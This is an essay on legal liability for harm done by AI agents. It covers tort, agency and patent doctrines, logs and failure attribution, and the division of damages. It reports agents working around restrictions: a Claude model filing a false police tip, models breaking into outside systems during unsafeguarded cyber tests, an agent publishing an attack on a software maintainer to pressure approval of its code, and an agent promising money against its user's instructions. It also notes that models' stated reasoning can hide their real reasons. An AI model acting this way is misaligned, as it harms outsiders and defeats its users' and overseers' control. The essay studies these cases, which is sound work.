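In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal.

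Here the developer was also the user. As far as anyone knows, no one at Anthropic had the false tip in mind, so under the conception rule the tip had no human author. But Anthropic built the model, chose what to use it for and decided to give it access to the live internet. It therefore could not argue, as Maverick could, that it had built a general tool and someone else had chosen the task, or, as Heyneman could, that it had relied on another company's product. If the tip had done serious damage, a court could have held Anthropic to account without first dividing responsibility between a developer and a user.

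Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which also shows how much control it had. In an American federal court, a victim generally cannot use a later precaution to prove that the company was careless, because allowing this could discourage repairs. If the company denies that it had control or that the precaution was feasible, the victim can use the precaution to prove that point.

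Product liability does not fit such a case very well. In the United States, it applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products, and a company that tests its own model may not count as having distributed it. The police would probably have to show negligence. The EU's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use, so a person injured there by an internal agent might have an easier claim.

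Other incidents that summer involved more than one organisation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models broke into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic was running the exercises with an outside company, Irregular, and a misunderstanding between the two had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the models were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards. Isolating the environment was therefore the main protection left for outsiders. Responsibility between Anthropic and Irregular should depend largely on which company had agreed to check the connection, and on whether the other had good reason to rely on it to do so.

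The same post describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The model's cyber safeguards were off in this test too, but its internet access was intentional. The institute was the user and knew more than almost any customer would about what the model might do, so it would have a weak complaint against Anthropic for supplying a dangerous product. An outsider whose system the model had entered would not have agreed to any of this, and could reasonably ask both organisations why a model without safeguards was on the open internet.

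## Treating the agent as employee, contractor or instrument

Courts were deciding who pays when a job goes wrong long before AI. An employer normally pays for harm that an employee does at work. A client normally does not pay for harm caused by the methods of an independent contractor, such as a roofing firm. A person who uses a tool badly pays for the harm that results. An AI agent somewhat resembles all three, and the comparison a court picks could decide whether the user, the developer or the victim bears the loss.

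### Employees

An employer is liable for the wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their jobs, even if it took every care in hiring and supervising them. This is the main example of vicarious liability, or liability for someone else's wrong because of your relationship with them. If a careless courier runs over a pedestrian, the pedestrian can claim from the courier company as well as from the courier.

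An employee can break his employer's rules and still be acting within the scope of his job. A courier who speeds to finish his round, against company rules, is still at work. Heyneman's agent likewise broke his instructions while pursuing his goal. If a human employee had made the same careless promise, the people in Davos could have claimed any resulting loss from Heyneman, however well he had worded his instructions. Applying this rule to AI agents would help outsiders, who cannot see what a user told his agent.

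A courier company is vicariously liable for a courier's actions only if the courier did wrong. An AI agent cannot owe anyone a duty, so it cannot breach one. Lavy, Munden and colleagues set out English law on this in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, written for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. The final version, published in summer 2026, does not bind courts but will probably influence them. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the taskforce concluded a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is also liable, which rules out vicarious liability for an AI system.

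A business can still be vicariously liable for a human employee who uses AI carelessly. If Heyneman had employed an assistant who started Tasklet without checking its settings, he would be liable for her carelessness. Because he started it himself, any carelessness he is liable for must be his own.

A court could try to avoid the problem by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have been careless and, if so, treating the agent as careless too. This might be a reasonable rule for a legislature to adopt. But a court that adopted it under existing law would be inventing a wrongdoer in order to hold someone else liable.

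### Contractors

A passer-by hit by a tile that a roofer dropped generally has to sue the roofing firm rather than the homeowner, because the homeowner asked for a new roof and the firm decided how to build it. Yao applies this rule to Davos, where Heyneman asked for a result but did not pick the agent's contacts, its negotiating positions or the terms it offered. Yao would therefore hold him liable for the agent's methods only if he controlled or knowingly approved them.

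Yao's comparison is weaker than it looks, because American courts consider whether the employer had the right to control the work as well as whether she exercised that right. A restaurant owner who never enters the kitchen still employs the chef. The user of an AI agent can usually change its instructions, withdraw a permission or stop it halfway through a task. Courts also consider whether the worker has her own business and tools, and an AI agent has no business of its own. By these measures, the agent is closer to a badly supervised employee than to a roofing firm. The comparison does reflect how little control a sleeping user has in practice, but Heyneman chose to go to bed while the agent worked.

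Like the conception rule, a rule based on how much control the user exercised would reward him for saying little. A user who carefully listed the steps his agent should take would look like an employer, while one who typed "sort it out" would look like a client.

Even a genuine client can be liable for carelessly choosing an incompetent contractor, for some especially dangerous kinds of work, and for duties that the law doesn't let him hand over. The UK taskforce gives the example of a National Health Service trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust can't avoid liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care it has taken on. The trust could try to recover some of the money from the developer. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) point out that such duties are rare, although they can also arise in prisons, care homes and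 schools. Heyneman owed the conference organisers no duty of this kind.

The contractor rule has the same gap as the employee rule. The passer-by can accept that the homeowner is not liable because she can sue the roofing firm. If an AI agent takes the firm's place, the user is still not liable, but the passer-by has nobody to sue unless some other rule makes another person liable.

### Instruments

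Treating the agent as a tool avoids the gap, because nobody has to ask whether a tool did wrong. A court looks at how the user handled it and whether the maker sold it with a defect. The American Law Institute took this approach in its 2006 restatement of agency law, which described computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them.

The best-known case about a chatbot's mistakes fits this model. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It said Moffatt could book at the normal price and claim the reduction afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference. Moffatt took the claim to the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which decides small disputes.

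Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). It found that the chatbot was just part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

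*Moffatt* is therefore a case about the airline's own carelessness rather than vicarious liability, and it is a modest precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, and Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees it as a small step from earlier cases about tools that followed a fixed program. According to Slaughter and May, the UK taskforce takes a similar view of chatbots. A business is likely to be responsible for false statements by a chatbot it presents as speaking on its behalf, but someone who only passes on AI output, labelled as such, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy.

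The tool comparison works less well when nobody was careless. If a user takes sensible precautions and the agent still does something harmful, the user has not misused it. The victim then bears the loss, unless the product was defective or a contract provides otherwise. Unlike a ladder, an agent can also do things its user never chose, and a defendant might argue that the agent's choice caused the harm rather than his own conduct.

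The taskforce answers this argument by comparing an autonomous AI system to a child. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, explains that a child's act, even a deliberate one, does not usually break the chain of causation. In an English case from 1955, a boy of nearly four wandered out of a council-run nursery school and onto a road, and a lorry driver died swerving to avoid him. The council had to pay because it had made it too easy for a small child to get out, and the judges did not need to ask whether the boy was liable.

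This comparison seems better than the others because it lets the agent make choices without having to be a wrongdoer. The question becomes who left the gate open. In the Davos case, the open gate was the agent's permission to promise money without asking, which either Shortwave or Heyneman could have removed. But the comparison doesn't show how to divide the loss between them, and a user usually knows much less about his agent than a nursery knows about small children.

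The taskforce concluded that the developer, the deployer or both are "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable (quoted in Pinsent Masons, *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*).

### The supplier as legal agent

A company that supplies AI can be someone's legal agent, even though its software cannot. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

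Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer, but the main federal laws against job discrimination also cover an employer's legal agents. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on that basis. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing suggested it recruited people for employers.

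In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group claim over age discrimination. In June 2026 the court allowed disability claims to proceed, based on allegations that the software may rely on signs such as gaps in employment, according to the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary. These rulings decide only which claims can go ahead, not whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

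*Mobley* suggests that when a business hands a decision to a supplier's system, a court can treat the supplier as having taken on the job. Unlike the AI agent, the supplier is a company that can be sued, and the court need not excuse the employers. However, this reasoning depends on the wording of discrimination laws, which a court can't rely on in an ordinary negligence claim. Workday's customers had also allegedly handed it a recognisable part of their business, whereas Shortwave could say that it sold Heyneman software and never agreed to get him into Davos.

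### Yao's framework

Yao tries to combine these models rather than choose among them. The framework sorts the particular step that did the harm, so one incident can fall under different rules at different moments. It distinguishes three types of interaction:

- In *pure tool use*, a person controls the system step by step, as with a calculator or a search engine. The usual rules on defects and warnings apply.
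- In *joint planning*, the person and the system each supply part of the plan. Usually the person sets a goal and the agent works out the steps, and Yao applies the contractor rule. When a person instead carries out the system's advice, as the lawyers in *Mata* did, Yao turns to the rules on professional negligence and misrepresentation.
- In *drift*, the agent replaces the person's goal with another that nobody gave it. Yao compares this to a worker who leaves the job on business of his own.

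Courts have long distinguished between a worker's *detour* and a *frolic*. If a van driver goes a few streets out of his way to buy lunch and hits a cyclist, he has made only a small detour, and his employer will probably be liable. If he takes the van to another city to visit a friend, he is on a frolic, and the employer is generally not liable for what he does there. Yao argues that a drifting agent is on a frolic, so the user's liability ends and the developer should be liable for a defective design.

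To tell joint planning from drift, a court would examine the interaction log, the time-stamped record of instructions, agent steps, tool use and approvals. It would check whether a person set an overall goal, whether a chain of subgoals or tool calls connects that goal to the harmful step, and whether the step was within the agent's stated abilities and permissions. It would also check whether the agent did something high-risk without confirmation, such as an act that is irreversible or affects an outsider. If so, the agent should have asked first, but that doesn't make the step drift.

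### The post about Scott Shambaugh

The coding agent that attacked a software maintainer in February 2026 is a harder test of these models than Davos. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. An agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small improvement to the code. Shambaugh turned it down, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). The post was about 1,100 words long.

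The agent's anonymous operator later came forward, called the project a "social experiment" and said he had not asked for the post. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh found that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the post about eight hours in. This supports the view that nobody was directing it throughout. Shambaugh told the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* that he thought the operator's account was more likely than not to be true.

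The operator had still done a good deal to shape the agent. He ran it with OpenClaw on a virtual machine and scheduled tasks for it to look for code to fix and check for replies. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reproduces the file that described the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a scientific programming god, and its instructions were not to stand down if it was right, not to "be an asshole" and not to leak private information. After those limits came the line "Everything else is fair game". The operator's day-to-day messages included "Any blog updates?" and "Respond how you want."

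Yao's questions give these answers:

| Question | Answer for the blog post |
|---|---|
| Did a person set an overall goal? | Yes: fix bugs in open-source projects, reply to comments and blog about the work |
| Does a chain of steps connect the goal to the post? | Debatable |
| Was the step within the agent's permissions? | It could publish posts, and nothing specifically ruled out writing about a named person |
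| Did it do something high-risk without confirmation? | Yes, it published accusations about an outsider |

Yao thinks the incident began as joint planning, moved towards drift when the agent turned criticism of its code into a personal attack, and raised a question of product design when it published without review. But Shambaugh believes that the post was meant to shame him into accepting the code. Putting pressure on the person who can say yes is an ugly but ordinary way to get something approved, and on that reading the attack was a means to the operator's goal. The public record may not settle the matter, and the operator has deleted the machines the agent ran on, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*

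It would be strange if much depended on whether the post was drift. If it was, the frolic rule would release the operator completely, even though he wrote the personality file and gave the agent a blog. Yao does not go that far, and says the operator's liability depends on how much freedom he knowingly gave the agent and whether he ignored warning signs. That approach is better, but it is the ordinary negligence test. The frolic rule releases an employer because the worker is acting for himself and can be held responsible. An agent that drifts can't be held responsible, and it is still running on accounts that its user set up.

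In a comment that Shambaugh reprinted, the agent objected to being compared to an employee, on the grounds that a boss can correct, retrain or dismiss a subordinate. But its operator had similar powers: he could rewrite the personality file, remove the agent's access to the blog or shut it down. He told it to act more professionally after it reported negative feedback, but left it running for six days after the post appeared. Those six days may be the strongest evidence against him, because by then he had good reason to know what his agent could do.

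Shambaugh would have other difficulties if he sued. A defamation claim normally requires a false statement of fact, and an accusation of prejudice may count as opinion. In England, he would also have to show that the operator published the post. The UK taskforce suggests asking whether a person participated in or authorised publication, which is more likely if that person reviewed the text or used AI to publish statements in the course of business. The operator did not read the post and seems not to have been running a business. A court that put too much weight on review would give operators a reason not to read what their agents write.

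### Does the contractor rule lead to the developer?

Yao argues that when an agent chooses harmful or high-risk means, the developer or deployer that left it unconstrained should be liable. On this view, the developer is like someone who equipped a contractor with dangerous tools.

The contractor rule alone doesn't make the developer liable. If a roofer's nail gun injures a passer-by, she doesn't gain a claim against the gun's manufacturer just because she can't sue the homeowner. She would have to show that the gun was defective or that the manufacturer was careless. Likewise, a developer is liable only if its product was defective or it was careless, whether or not the user counts as a client.

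This hardly matters in the Davos case, because there is a good argument that Tasklet should have asked before promising money. It matters much more to Shambaugh, who might well have no one to claim from if the contractor rule released the operator. OpenClaw is free software that the operator ran himself, and he switched between models from several companies, so none of them saw everything the agent was doing. Product liability also rarely covers reputational damage.

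The argument works better if the contractor is the company rather than the software. Someone who pays a company to run an agent could be said to have hired the company, which then uses software instead of staff. The company can be careless, take out insurance and raise its prices to cover the risk, as a roofing firm can. *Mobley* lends this some support. Whether the argument fits Shortwave depends on what the company agreed to do, and its terms of service probably promise much less than a roofing contract. The argument doesn't fit a hobbyist who downloads an agent and runs it at home, because he has hired nobody.

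### Direction or control

Conception plays no part in deciding who has infringed a patent. A person infringes by making, using or selling the invention without permission, even without copying it or knowing that the patent existed. The machinist who got no credit for building the pump can still infringe by building it, if someone else holds the patent. Knowledge matters only for people who help or encourage others to infringe.

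Sometimes different people carry out different steps of a patented method, and no one performs all of it alone. The full Federal Circuit dealt with this problem in *Akamai v. Limelight* (2015). Akamai had rights to a patented method for delivering web content through a network of servers. Limelight carried out most of the steps, and its customers did the rest, including labelling the content they wanted it to deliver.

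The court held that one party is responsible for steps that others perform if it directs or controls them, or if they are all part of a joint enterprise. A joint enterprise needs an agreement, a common purpose, a shared financial interest and an equal right of control. Direction or control includes ordinary legal agency and contracts to perform a step. It also includes cases where a company makes a benefit conditional on performing a step and sets how or when the step is performed. Limelight's contract required customers to do the labelling if they wanted to use the service, and the company told them how to do it. The court therefore upheld the jury's finding that Limelight had infringed.

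*Akamai* weakens the case for using conception to assign liability, because patent law itself doesn't use it that way. To decide who was liable for a wrong that several parties carried out, the judges relied on agency and tort law and didn't ask who had the idea.

The damage is limited because infringement is an unusual wrong. The patent already describes the forbidden act and liability is strict, so a court has little reason to ask what the infringer was thinking. Intentions often do matter in tort law, and conception remains a useful way to identify someone who misused an agent on purpose, though it is much less useful for everyone else.

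For those other cases, direction or control is probably the better patent test. The man who ran MJ Rathbun did not conceive the attack on Shambaugh, but he scheduled the agent's work and wrote the file that set its manner. He therefore directed the agent considerably, though perhaps not in writing this particular post. Heyneman set very little beyond the goal, while Shortwave decided what the agent could do without asking. Under this test, the operator bears more responsibility in the first case and the company bears more in the second, which seems right. The test also relies on settings, schedules and instructions, which are easier to establish than what someone had in mind.

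However, the *Akamai* test was made for people and companies, and an agent isn't one of the "others" whom a party can direct. Patent courts have dealt with machines separately. In *SiRF v. ITC* (2010), the Federal Circuit treated a maker of GPS chips as having performed the steps that its software carried out automatically in customers' devices. In *Ericsson v. D-Link* (2014), it refused to attribute steps to the maker when all of them took place on a product that someone else controlled. By analogy, a company that runs an agent on its own servers would be responsible for more of the agent's steps than a developer whose code a hobbyist runs at home.

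The direction-or-control test also can't replace the question of fault. Once a court finds that Limelight controlled its customers' steps, Limelight has infringed, whether or not it was careful. Negligence law, however, would not hold a user liable if he directed an agent with great care and it still injured someone. The test also makes the controlling party answer for everything the others did, so it can't be used to decide how much Heyneman and Shortwave should each pay if each controlled part of what happened in Davos.

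## Proving who chose what

Heyneman says the sponsorship went against his instructions, but he has an obvious reason to say so. A court would want to see the instructions themselves and find out where the idea of a sponsorship came from and who had allowed the agent to accept one without being asked.

### Why an inventor's word is not enough

An American inventor who claims to have had an idea on a certain date must support the claim with other evidence. The Federal Circuit's *Global Health Solutions LLC v. Selner* (2025) explains that this is because inventors may be tempted to tell a self-serving story, and even honest ones can convince themselves that an idea was theirs. Judges consider all the relevant evidence when deciding whether the inventor's story is credible. They don't require a high degree of corroboration or documents from the time, according to Filewrapper's *Federal Circuit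 sheds light on corroboration standards for testimony in IPR proceedings* (2022).

Marc Selner and Bradley Burnam had worked together on a wound ointment, and each said he had thought of heating its two main ingredients separately before mixing them. Selner described the method in an email to Burnam at 12:55 p.m. on 14 February 2014. Burnam described it in an email to Selner at 4:04 p.m. Selner won, partly because the mail server had recorded the times and addresses automatically, so they counted as independent of his word.

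In October 2026 the same court applied this reasoning to files on an inventor's own computer. In *Google v. Valtrus*, Google challenged a patent on merging results from several search engines, citing another application filed about five weeks earlier. An older law governed the patent and allowed its owner, Valtrus, to respond by proving that the inventor had conceived the invention before that earlier filing and had worked on it diligently until he filed his own application. Valtrus produced the inventor's declaration, his original descriptions of the invention, and the authorship and time stamps that Microsoft Word had attached to them. Google objected that the inventor controlled all of this evidence. IP Update's *Computer metadata corroborates conception* explains that the judges let the metadata support his testimony because he had not written it, although his own unwitnessed documents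 would not have been enough alone. *CAFC Agrees Google Failed to Show Unpatentability of Claims* (Esfandiari, 2026) reports that the decision is precedential, so later panels of the court will normally follow it.

However, the judges assumed the metadata was authentic without ruling on it. Selner's time stamps came from AOL's server, which he did not run, whereas a person can change the clock on his own computer.

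Tort law has no such corroboration rule, so a jury could simply believe Heyneman. The distinction between what a person writes and what a machine records automatically is still useful, because an agent's log contains both kinds. A time stamp or a list of tools used is like the mail server's data, while the agent's explanation of what it did is much less reliable.

### A log of the Davos night

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes what a full log contains. For the whole run, it includes the task, the system's design, and each agent's prompts and tools. For each step, it includes the agent that acted, everything the agent received and produced, and the name, inputs, output and status of any tool it used. A court dividing responsibility would also need details such as exact times, the model version, any approvals, and the permission settings with a note of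 who last changed them.

The log of Heyneman's agent is not public. An invented one might look like this, with the first appearance of the sponsorship in bold:

| Entry | Time | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22:41 | User | Asks for a speaking slot in Davos, or at least some meetings, and says to keep costs low |
| 2 | 22:41 | Settings | Agent may send messages without asking; no spending limit; both are factory defaults |
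| 3 | 22:43 | Agent | Plans to find people connected with the event and text them |
| 4 | 23:30 | Messaging tool | Sends a businessman a request for a slot |
| **5** | **01:17** | **Incoming message** | **Businessman offers a slot with a 24,000-franc sponsorship** |
| 6 | 01:18 | Agent | Writes that the sponsorship achieves the user's goal |
| 7 | 01:18 | Messaging tool | Accepts the offer in the user's name |
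| 8 | 07:05 | User | Opens the agent's summary |

In this version, the idea for the promise came from the businessman, not Heyneman, and the agent adopted it within a minute. Heyneman's instruction to keep costs low also makes it harder to argue that he was careless. Entry 2 is evidence of Shortwave's responsibility, because Shortwave had chosen the defaults. If the entry instead recorded that Heyneman had switched off a confirmation step the week before, much of the blame would move to him.

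The sponsorship could also have appeared earlier, in entry 3, which would mean that the agent thought of it before anyone offered it. If Shortwave had a standing instruction to look for paid options when free ones fail, the company would have had at least this kind of step in mind. The customer's copy of the log might not include that instruction.

No entry records an approval. That is good evidence that nobody approved the promise, but only if the system would have recorded an approval.

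### Why the agent accepted

Entry 6 may not give the agent's real reason for accepting, because a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints to the answers into test questions. The models, which are now old, often used a hint without mentioning it. Heyneman's agent might have accepted because its training rewarded finished tasks or because the businessman was pushy, and in either case it could have written the same sentence about the user's goal.

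Investigators can rerun the agent with something changed. For example, an expert could add "spend nothing" to the prompt, repeat the run fifty times and count how often the agent still agrees to pay. This would be better evidence of the effect of Heyneman's wording than entry 6. But the expert would need the same model and settings, which the company may have replaced by then, and could only simulate the businessman.

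A log also doesn't show what Heyneman meant by "low", or whether Shortwave's staff already knew that the agent made expensive promises. The company's test results and customer complaints are more likely to contain evidence of what the staff knew.

### When there is no log

Shortwave runs Tasklet as an online service, so it probably holds most of the log. The company that trained the model may hold a copy of the requests it received. A hobbyist who runs OpenClaw at home may have the only full record and can delete it. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh did so when he deleted the agent's machines.

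A person who sues generally has to prove each part of the claim, so gaps in the record usually help the defendant. But a defendant who says that the victim was also careless normally has to prove it. If no record shows who switched off a confirmation step, Shortwave would find it hard to blame Heyneman for doing so.

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other. If a party destroys a record, the court may assume the record would have hurt that party's case, which is called an *adverse inference*. For electronic records, federal courts do this only if the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, though they can order milder remedies if the party lost the record through carelessness. The duty to preserve records begins only when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable. Heyneman could complain the next morning, but the stranger on the gym's waiting list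 might not learn for months that an agent had removed him. By then, a company that routinely deletes logs after thirty days would have deleted the record without breaking this rule.

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, but the claimant must still prove that the defect caused the damage.

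The disclosure duty covers evidence the company has, so it seems to do little about a log the company never kept. Companies also have a legitimate reason to delete logs, which contain private messages, including those of outsiders such as the businessman. A sensible compromise would be to keep a short record of settings, approvals and high-stakes actions for longer than the full logs. If a company could easily have kept such a record and didn't, a court should be reluctant to let it benefit from the resulting doubt.

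### Agents from several companies

Suppose Tasklet had passed the job to another company's event-booking agent, which had bargained with an AI sales agent working for the organisers. Shortwave's log would contain the request it sent and the result it got back. The booking company would know what its agent had received but not what Heyneman had typed, and neither company would have the sales agent's instructions. The instruction "Keep costs low" could be lost at the first handover, and Heyneman might have no way of finding out.

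Experiments by Chen and colleagues give some idea of how much complete logs matter. They had AI systems read the logs of 220 failed runs and name the agent and the step responsible. With full logs, their main method found the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. When the logs showed only what the agents produced, without background information or anything the agents had received, accuracy fell to 54% and 17%. A company examining another company's agent from outside has similarly limited information.

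A court can order each company to produce its part of the record, though this is slower and less certain when the companies are in different countries. The parts are easier to put together if every agent attaches the same task number to its messages and passes on the user's original limits word for word. Heyneman's side could then find the handover where "keep costs low" went missing.

### Finding the step automatically

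Real logs can run to hundreds of entries, so researchers have tried to automate the search for what went wrong. Much of this work uses Who&When, a 2025 dataset of 184 failed runs by groups of agents, in which human experts marked the agent responsible and the decisive step. The decisive step is usually defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved the right table at step 12. The decisive step was step 16, where another agent overlooked a film in that table, and the wrong total came out at step 19.

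Their method maps how each step used information from earlier ones, then looks for the mistake that spread. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works back from the final result through the handovers between agents, and also tests its method on much longer runs, averaging 156 steps. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small program to rank the steps by their wording. The paper used Who&When Pro, a larger dataset. Its makers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed (*ReCast*, 2026).

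| Failures tested | Method | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | A 2025 method that gives a model the whole log, rerun on a 2026 model | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Who&When | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro (inserted errors) | Duan and colleagues | 85.1% | 88.5% |
| 220 natural failures with full logs | Chen and colleagues, with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Runs averaging 156 steps | Luo and colleagues | 52.3% | 23.6% |

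The result for inserted errors is by far the least relevant to a court. The program still found 86.8% of the steps after the researchers hid the words that carried the content, so it may have relied partly on how inserted errors are written. It found the exact step in only 27.1% of natural failures. When Duan and colleagues tested it on types of agent system absent from its training data, it scored 49.0%, no better than always choosing the last step (49.4%).

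A more powerful model does not necessarily help. Luo and colleagues' method found the exact step in 46.7% of the Who&When runs with the lightweight model GLM-5.3-Flash and in 46.2% with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Proving who chose what is difficult partly because there may be no single right answer. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three screened experts independently marked 289 failed runs, and they disagreed about which steps were responsible in up to about 60% of cases. Each side in a lawsuit could probably find an honest expert to support it.

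Which step gets the blame also depends on the definition. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) looks for the earliest step at which a run started to go wrong, which can come before the decisive one. Chen and colleagues move the blame to a later step if an agent there was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it. In the invented log, the run arguably started to go wrong at entry 3, with a plan that ignored cost, while the decisive step was the acceptance at entry 7. If Tasklet had included a second agent to check promises, and it had let this one through, Chen and colleagues would blame the checker.

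Tasklet apparently had no such checker. That missing safeguard is the best argument against Shortwave, but a method that picks out a step cannot identify it. The "responsible agent" in these experiments is also software, so a court would still have to work out which person or company answers for it. At their current accuracy, these tools could help a lawyer decide which entries to read first, but a court shouldn't treat their output as proof.

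### Signed mandates

Recording important choices clearly when people make them would make it easier to prove who chose what. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025 for purchases by AI agents, does this with *mandates*, which are cryptographically signed digital records. Anyone with the right key can check who signed a mandate and whether it has changed since.

The original version separates two kinds of consent. An *intent mandate* records what the user wants and on what conditions, such as two concert tickets for under $200, so that the agent can buy them while the user is away. It can include the agent's restatement of the request, so the user can notice a misunderstanding before signing. A *cart mandate* records the user's approval of a specific purchase, including the items and the price. A third record, the *payment mandate*, shows the bank and the card network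 that an agent was involved.

An intent mandate is roughly a goal with limits, while a cart mandate shows that the user agreed to a specific purchase. If an agent spends $900 under a signed $200 mandate, the user can prove that the purchase went beyond his instructions, and he doesn't have to rely on his memory or the company's log. But a signature doesn't prove that he read or understood what he signed, and an intent mandate worded as "whatever it takes" protects him very little.

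The protocol provides evidence, but who bears the loss still depends on the card networks' rules, the parties' contracts and the law. A bank might refund the $900 and recover it from the seller, who might then blame the agent's developer.

Mandates might not have helped in Davos. Heyneman's agent promised the money in a text message, and a payment protocol has no effect until someone tries to pay. Mandates would have protected him only if the organisers had required a signed one before treating any sponsorship as agreed.

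## Dividing the damages

Good records can show that Heyneman set the goal, that Shortwave set the permissions and that the agent accepted the sponsorship, but not how much each party should pay. Courts usually work that out in four steps. They decide which parties are legally liable, give each a percentage of the responsibility, decide whom the victim can collect from, and let anyone who paid more than their share recover the excess from the others, a claim called *contribution*.

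### Setting the percentages

Most American states use *comparative fault*, under which a jury gives each responsible party a share of one total. *What Are We Comparing in Comparative Negligence?* (Edelman, 2007) reproduces a verdict form from Colorado. Jurors first say whether the defendant was negligent and whether that negligence caused the loss, then answer the same two questions about the victim. If all four answers are yes, they divide 100% of the fault between the defendant and the victim. They state the total damages separately, and the judge works out what the defendant owes.

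In some states, a victim who is 90% to blame can still recover 10% of the damages. In most, a victim recovers nothing if their share of the blame reaches 50% or, in some of these states, exceeds it. Maryland, Virginia, North Carolina, Alabama and the District of Columbia keep an older rule under which a careless victim normally recovers nothing.

The form gives jurors no guidance on how to choose the numbers. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* lists two factors in its volume on apportioning liability. One is the nature of each person's risky conduct, including whether they knew about the risk, were indifferent to it or intended the harm. The other is the strength of the causal connection between the conduct and the harm, which depends partly on timing and on how indirect the connection is.

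The conception test is relevant to the first factor. Under that factor, a user who orders a forged invoice should get a much larger share of the damages than a company that only failed to stop him. The second factor tends to count against whoever acted closest to the harm. A user who switched off a confirmation step an hour beforehand is more directly connected to the harm than the company that trained the model a year earlier.

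Edelman, a professor of mathematics and law, argues that the result also depends on how a jury measures carelessness. Suppose a deployer should have spent 100 hours testing an agent and spent 50, while a user should have spent ten hours supervising it and spent none. In absolute terms, the deployer fell short by 50 hours and the user by ten, which makes the deployer 83% responsible. Relative to what each should have done, the deployer fell short by 50% and the user by 100%, which makes the user 67% responsible. Edelman recommends the absolute measure when one party's care can replace the other's, and the relative measure when each party's care makes the other's more effective.

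The relative measure is probably more useful for agents, because there is often no common unit for comparing faults such as a vague prompt and a missing spending cap. Edelman accepts that jurors may ignore such methods and pick whatever percentages produce a payment they consider fair.

In England and Wales, a judge divides the loss between defendants under the *Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978*. Each contribution must be "just and equitable" given that defendant's responsibility for the damage. The Court of Appeal said in *Re-Source America International Ltd. v Platt Site Services Ltd. and Another* (2004) that causation is likely to be the most important factor, but not the only one. In another case a year later, it said that factors unrelated to causation should have only a limited role, according to Litigation Letter's *Assessing contribution*. An English judge therefore has less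 freedom than an American jury to increase a company's share for its bad attitude.

### Collecting the money

Suppose a restaurant asks its agent to find cold-storage space for the weekend. The agent exploits a flaw in a warehouse's booking system and cancels a fish wholesaler's reservation, and $100,000 worth of fish spoils. A jury finds the restaurant, as user, 20% responsible because it ignored a warning that the agent had done something similar before. The business that offered the agent, the deployer, gets 30% for giving it overly broad permissions, and the developer gets 50% for leaving out a basic check. (To keep the sums simple, the warehouse gets no share.)

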